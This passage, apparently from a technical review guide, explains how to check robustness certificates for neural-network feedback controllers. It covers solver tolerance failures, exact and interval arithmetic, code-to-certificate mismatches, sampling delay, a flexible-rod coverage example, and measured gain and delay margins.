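Both eigenvalues of X are positive, and the largest eigenvalue of AᵀX + XA is only 10⁻⁹. A solver that tolerates violations up to 10⁻⁸ could accept this X. If the cart starts at 1 metre per second, V falls for 500 seconds and then rises without limit, so a simulation that stops before the rise would appear to confirm the certificate.

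Requiring the strict inequality exposes this fault. The top-left entry of AᵀX + XA is zero for every X, so the matrix's largest eigenvalue can never be negative. Scaling X so that its smallest eigenvalue is 1 also makes the fault easier to see, since the violation grows from 10⁻⁹ to 0.0013. A high ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of X, here over a million, is a reason to check the certificate more closely.

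Optimisation researchers call such a problem *weakly infeasible*: it has no solution, but some candidates violate the constraints by arbitrarily little. *An echelon form of weakly infeasible semidefinite programs* (2021) presents a collection of these problems. The commercial solver MOSEK detected infeasibility in none of them, and SDPA-GMP, which can calculate with a precision of 10⁻²⁰⁰, detected it only in some of the smaller ones. In the tests in *Exact duals and short certificates of infeasibility and weak infeasibility* (2015), solvers that failed to detect infeasibility mostly returned an error status, which wastes the developer's time but does not produce a false certificate.

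A solver can also report success when its answer is wrong. Kočvara (2026), in *Failure Modes of Interior-Point SDP Solvers on Moment–SOS Hierarchies*, gave seven solvers a semidefinite program whose exact optimal value is −1/99, about −0.0101. Four reported an optimal and feasible solution, with values of −0.0101, −0.0128, −0.0469 and −0.0609. The last is about six times the true value. A fifth reported reduced accuracy and returned −0.0191 for both the problem and its dual. Both values were nearly twice the true one, although engineers often read such agreement as a sign of convergence.

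Kočvara's programs come from high-degree polynomial optimisation, where double precision quickly becomes inadequate. The 21 × 21 problem for the cart controller is less numerically demanding. A certificate with a polynomial V comes from a program closely related to Kočvara's, so rechecking it matters more.

A developer also cannot rule these errors out in advance. *Measures and LMI for space launcher robust control validation* (2012) points out that nobody had proved that the available solvers were backward stable, meaning that their output exactly solves a slightly changed problem. It adds that the same limitation affects every validation method based on linear matrix inequalities.

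Errors are most likely near the limit of feasibility. *Computation of minimal periods for ordinary differential equations* (2025) describes solver output with slightly negative eigenvalues where there should be none, especially close to the optimal value of the search parameter. A bisection for the largest α ends at such a point. In the worked example, no certificate exists above α = 2/3. At α = 0.666667, which is 2/3 rounded up, the matrix's largest eigenvalue is only 4·10⁻⁷, so a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would accept a false claim.

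The remedy is to claim a slightly smaller α than the bisection found. At α = 0.66 the same example has a slack of about 0.007, and at α = 0.6 about 0.07, both far above any solver error.

### Exact and interval arithmetic

With enough slack, the reviewer can turn the numerical check into a proof by repeating it in exact arithmetic. The trained weights need no rounding, because every floating-point number is a fraction. The reviewer can round X, Λp and Λk to short decimals first, since any values that satisfy the inequality form a valid certificate.

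The reviewer then factorises the matrix as LDLᵀ, where L is triangular and D is diagonal, using ordinary elimination with fractions to avoid rounding. D has as many negative entries as the matrix has negative eigenvalues. For the worked example at α = 0.6, the entries of D are −0.848, −0.1104/0.848 and −0.0724/0.1104. All three are negative, so the inequality holds. *Computational complexity of static output feedback stabilization* (2026) recommends the same factorisation for checking Lyapunov certificates.

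The plant data need the same care. Katsamaki and Rouillier give a stable polynomial with fractional coefficients that becomes unstable when a program reads its coefficients in double precision. A mass of 1.2 kg should therefore enter the exact check as 6/5.

Fractions grow longer with every elimination step, so exact arithmetic becomes slow for large networks. Interval arithmetic instead replaces each number with a range guaranteed to contain it. If the resulting range excludes zero, the sign is proven. Otherwise, the reviewer raises the precision and tries again.

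More precision does not help when the intervals come from uncertain plant data. Katsamaki and Rouillier varied the coefficients of (s + 1)⁶ by 12.5%, and three signs stayed undecided even at 1000 bits, although every polynomial in the family is stable. Physical uncertainty therefore belongs in an uncertainty block, and the intervals should cover only rounding error.

For hundreds of activations, a Cholesky factorisation is usually enough. This fast elimination method succeeds only if the matrix is positive definite, up to rounding error. *Nonlinear Craig Interpolant Generation* (2019) uses a theorem that bounds this error. The reviewer negates the matrix, subtracts a multiple of the identity larger than the bound, and runs the factorisation in double precision. If the factorisation succeeds, the inequality holds. *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (2007)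 describes another method, used in the VSDP software, that combines approximate eigenvalues with Weyl's theorem and a guaranteed error bound.

### The controller that runs on the hardware

A certificate applies only to the controller it was proved for, so the reviewer should run the deployed code and the certified matrices on the same measurements, starting with zero, and compare the commands. If the code outputs a nonzero command when the measurement is zero, the controller has a bias that Lemma 3.1 does not allow.

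Training software often rescales measurements before they reach the network. Subtracting an average acts as a bias and dividing by a spread changes the first weight matrix, so the certified controller should include both steps.

Engineers also often store weights with fewer digits to save memory or time. The reviewer can check the stored weights without a new search by putting them into the matrix, keeping X, Λp and Λk, and checking the eigenvalues again. In the worked example with α = 0.6, the certificate still holds if coarse rounding turns the coefficient −2 into −1.9. It correctly fails at −1.8, because the loop then diverges from distant starting points at any gain below 0.56, and the class allows the actuator's gain to fall to 0.54.

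Rounding the *commands* to fixed steps is a different matter. Near zero it acts like a dead zone, which lies outside the class.

The code also has to reproduce how the controller's internal state evolves. Junnarkar and colleagues define their controller in continuous time and advance it with a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method in steps of 1 millisecond. At that step size, the method is stable only for real controller poles down to about −2785. With a pole at −3000, the corresponding part of the state decays in the certified controller but grows by 37.5% per step in the code. Lemma 3.1 does not limit how fast the controller's poles may be, so the reviewer should compare them with the step size.

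### Sampling and computing time

A digital controller reads the sensors once per period T, computes a command and holds it until the next one is ready. Holding delays the command by half a period on average, and computing can add up to one more period. The total delay can reach about 1.5T, which is a phase lag of 1.5ωT radians at frequency ω. Seiler and colleagues name embedded processors as a typical source of phase error.

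| Sampling period | Lag at 10 rad/s | Lag at 100 rad/s | Frequency where the lag reaches 20° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 0.86° | 8.6° | 233 rad/s |
| 10 ms | 8.6° | 86° | 23 rad/s |

The last column uses the 20° phase margin that α = 0.353 guarantees at σ = 0 if only the phase changes. Sampling every 1 ms uses little of that margin in a loop that reacts at 10 rad/s. At 100 rad/s, sampling every 10 ms adds a phase lag of more than four times the margin.

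The figure of 1.5 periods is a close approximation. Near zero, the controller in the worked example behaves like ũ = −3x, and the loop tolerates a delay of up to 0.435 seconds. Dividing by 1.5 gives a longest sampling period of 0.290 seconds. The exact calculation, with each command computed from the previous sample, gives ln(4/3) = 0.288 seconds.

Comparing the delay's phase lag with the phase allowance shows whether the delay matters, but the certificate still does not cover the delay, because at σ = 0 the class M_α contains no pure delay. If the lag is more than a small part of the allowance, the developer should include the delay in the nominal plant and run the test again. This leaves the margin α for errors that are not known in advance. A common approximation for a delay of h seconds is (1 − hs/2)/(1 + hs/2), which adds one state per input. Sampling with a varying period needs its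 own analysis, since a fixed delay does not represent it.

### Coverage: the flexible rod

The published rod example shows why a reviewer should check the plant as well as the matrix. The certified model is rigid and the simulated one is flexible, but both are linear, so the reviewer can divide one by the other.

The rigid model is 1/(1.2s²), from force to position. With steel's stiffness of 200 GPa, the ratio of the flexible model to the rigid one is

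f(s) = (−0.016s² + 1.08s + 7540) / (0.126s² + 1.08s + 7540).

At each frequency, δ = 2(f − 1)/(f + 1) must stay below 0.353 in magnitude.

| Frequency (rad/s) | Magnitude of f | Phase of f | \|δ\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0° | 0.002 |
| 50 | 1.05 | 0° | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1.23 | 0° | 0.20 |
| 128 | 1.43 | 0° | 0.35 |
| 200 | 3.27 | −3° | 1.07 |
| 244 | 32 | −83° | 1.98 |
| 300 | 2.34 | −173° | 4.9 |
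| 1000 | 0.20 | −177° | 3.0 |

Above about 128 rad/s, the rod's δ stays outside the disk. A stiffer rod would only move this exit to a higher frequency, because the high-frequency limit of |δ| does not depend on the stiffness.

The certificate therefore proves nothing about the flexible rod. That loop may well be stable, but it would need a separate proof.

The calculation also shows how much two gaps in the published data matter. The total mass includes a term m_r that has no stated value. The figure of 1.2 kg assumes that m_r is 0.1 kg, but leaving it out only moves the exit from the disk from 128 to 129 rad/s, so this gap is harmless. The apparent misprint in Young's modulus is serious, because the printed value describes a rod with almost no stiffness and moves the exit to 2.7 rad/s. Junnarkar and colleagues have published their code, and a reviewer should look there for the value they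 used in training.

The simulation also clips the force at ±20 N. Clipping stays inside the class only while the network commands less than about 28.6 N. The rod's tip can start up to 1.44 metres from the centre, so a controller that initially commands more than 20 N per metre of measured offset can exceed 28.6 N. The reviewer needs a proof that the commands stay below this limit, or at least a log of the largest commands.

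In this case the reviewer can easily try the repair by replacing the two-state rigid model with the four-state flexible one and testing the same controller again. The search then has 38 unknowns and a 23 × 23 matrix. If the search succeeds, the certificate covers the flexible rod and a class of plants around it. If it fails, the developer can retrain with the flexible model in the projection step, or use a frequency weight and a controller that reacts little near the resonance.

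### What the claim may cover

Lemma 3.1 concerns errors at the plant *input*. In a linear loop with one input and one output, a sensor error has the same effect as an actuator error, but this is not true when the controller is a neural network. In the earlier example with ẋ = x + u and ũ = −3tanh(x), the loop recovers from starting points up to |x| = 2.03 if the actuator delivers 70% of each command, and up to |x| = 2.90 if the sensor reports 70% of the true state. The sensor error does less harm in this loop but could do more in another. A claim about sensor errors needs its own uncertainty block at the plant output.

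The reviewer should also ask where the certificate holds. Lemma 3.1 covers all starting states, but only for the linear plant model, which for an aircraft usually describes flight at one speed and altitude. Certificates at several speeds do not cover changes from one speed to another.

Certificates from branch and bound cover a box, but not every point in the box is a safe starting point. In an example by Li and colleagues, the verifier α,β-CROWN checks that V falls at every state in a square from −2 to 2. A state near a corner can still leave the square at the next step, so only starting points in a set V ≤ ρ that fits inside the square are safe. The largest such set fills 79% of the square for V = x₁² + x₂², but only 8% for V = x₁² + 100x₂².

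The example also requires V to fall by at least 10% per step but allows an error of 10⁻⁶, so V is guaranteed to decrease only while it is above 10⁻⁵. The verifier returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", and a reviewer should treat "unknown" as a missing proof.

Stability is also less than most specifications ask for. The certificate sets no limit on how long the loop takes to settle or how closely it follows a moving target. It does give a limit on the state, which developers can easily overlook. Since V never exceeds its starting value, any combination cᵀx of the states satisfies

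|cᵀx(t)| ≤ √(cᵀX⁻¹c · V(x(0))).

Suppose X = [2, 1; 1, 1] and the loop starts at rest, 1 metre from the centre. Then V(x(0)) = 2, so for every plant in the class the position stays within 1.41 metres and the speed within 2 metres per second. If the specification allows only 1.2 metres, the certificate does not show that the loop meets it. The same formula can bound the signals the controller uses to compute its command, which helps show that clipping stays inside the class.

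### Measuring margins on the loop

Every check so far relies on a model. A measurement on the real loop includes whatever the models leave out.

The simplest method is to multiply the command by a factor in software and raise the factor slowly until oscillations stop dying away. The largest factor at which they still die away is the upper gain margin. To measure the delay margin, the engineer delays each command by a growing number of samples. Both tests bring the loop close to instability, so on valuable hardware it is safer to apply only the change the loop must tolerate, such as factors of 0.70 and 1.43, and confirm that the loop still settles.

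A test signal avoids this risk and measures the disk margin itself. The engineer adds a small sine wave to the command and records the command ũ before the addition and the plant input u after it. Each recording gives a complex number at the test frequency, with an amplitude and a phase. The sensitivity is S = u/(u − ũ), and for σ = 0 the disk margin at that frequency is

α(ω) = |u − ũ| / |(u + ũ)/2|.

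These are the signals w and v of the uncertainty block, except that the injected sine wave replaces the unknown error. For the loop L(s) = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10), a sine wave of amplitude 1 just below 2 rad/s produces an average signal of amplitude 2.18, so the margin is 1/2.18 ≈ 0.46.

The engineer repeats this over many frequencies, spaced closely enough to catch narrow peaks. Katsamaki and Rouillier sampled a lightly damped oscillator at 200 frequencies and found a peak gain of 22. The true peak is about 500, but they missed it because it is narrower than the gap between samples. A disk margin is the inverse of such a peak, so such a sweep could overstate a margin more than twentyfold. The flexible rod's resonance at 244 rad/s is only about 9 rad/s wide, so a sweep there needs steps of 1 or 2 rad/s.

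The measured margin also depends on the size of the test signal, because the controller is nonlinear, so a measurement at one amplitude cannot characterize the whole loop. In the worked example, testing with slow, very small signals would give a margin near 1, while testing with slow, very large signals would give a margin near 0.67.

### Margins of learned controllers

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2025) reports gain and delay margins for controllers trained with four learning algorithms, and for a classical linear controller (LQI) designed for the same cost function. The three simulated systems are a chemical reactor, two masses joined by a spring, and the steering of an underwater vehicle. The table gives the range over the four learned controllers, with gain margins in decibels as the paper defines them.

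| Plant | Gain margin, LQI | Gain margin, learned | Delay margin, LQI | Delay margin, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 40.0 dB | 1.8–2.5 dB | 1.70 s | 0.7–1.6 s |
| Two masses | 21.2 dB | 1.4–2.9 dB | 0.17 s | 0.25–0.52 s |
| Underwater vehicle | 25.3 dB | 13.3–16.5 dB | 0.69 s | 0.32–0.42 s |

A disk margin of 0.353 at σ = 0 requires a gain margin of at least 3.1 dB. On these figures, none of the eight learned controllers for the reactor and the two masses could meet it, although all of them tracked their targets well. For the two masses, however, every learned controller tolerates more delay than the linear one.

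A margin for small signals does not cover a rudder at its limit, for any type of controller. In a harder test of the underwater vehicle, Agyei and colleagues raised the target tenfold so that the rudder reached its limits, and added dynamics that were absent from training. The linear controller, which had the largest margins in the normal test, went into growing oscillations because its integrator kept accumulating error while the rudder was at its limit, a problem known as windup. All four learned controllers stayed stable, with gain margins between 2.8 and 7.6 dB.

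Agyei and colleagues define both margins through the frequency response of a linear loop but do not describe how they obtained such a response from a neural network. They flew the controllers on a small quadrotor but report no margins for those flights. The reported margins are therefore useful for comparing controllers in simulation but are not measurements on hardware.

### Comparing the measurement with the certificate

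A measurement tests one real plant, including its true delays and vibrations, but only on one day and at the chosen amplitudes. The certificate covers every plant in the class and every starting state, but it applies to the real plant only if that plant belongs to the class. The same sweep can help check this, because it also gives the plant's response from u to the sensor, which lets the reviewer compare |δ| with α as in the rod example.

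A measured margin can be smaller than the certified one without refuting the certificate, because the certificate covers the total change from the nominal plant. Suppose the certificate allows gains up to 1.43 times the nominal value, and the real actuator is already 20% stronger than the model. The loop may then become unstable when the engineer raises the gain by another 19%, because 1.2 × 1.19 = 1.43. If the loop becomes unstable while the total change is still inside the certified class, one of the earlier checks has missed a fault. The most likely faults are an unmodelled delay, a resonance above the tested frequencies, or a difference between the deployed code and the certified matrices.
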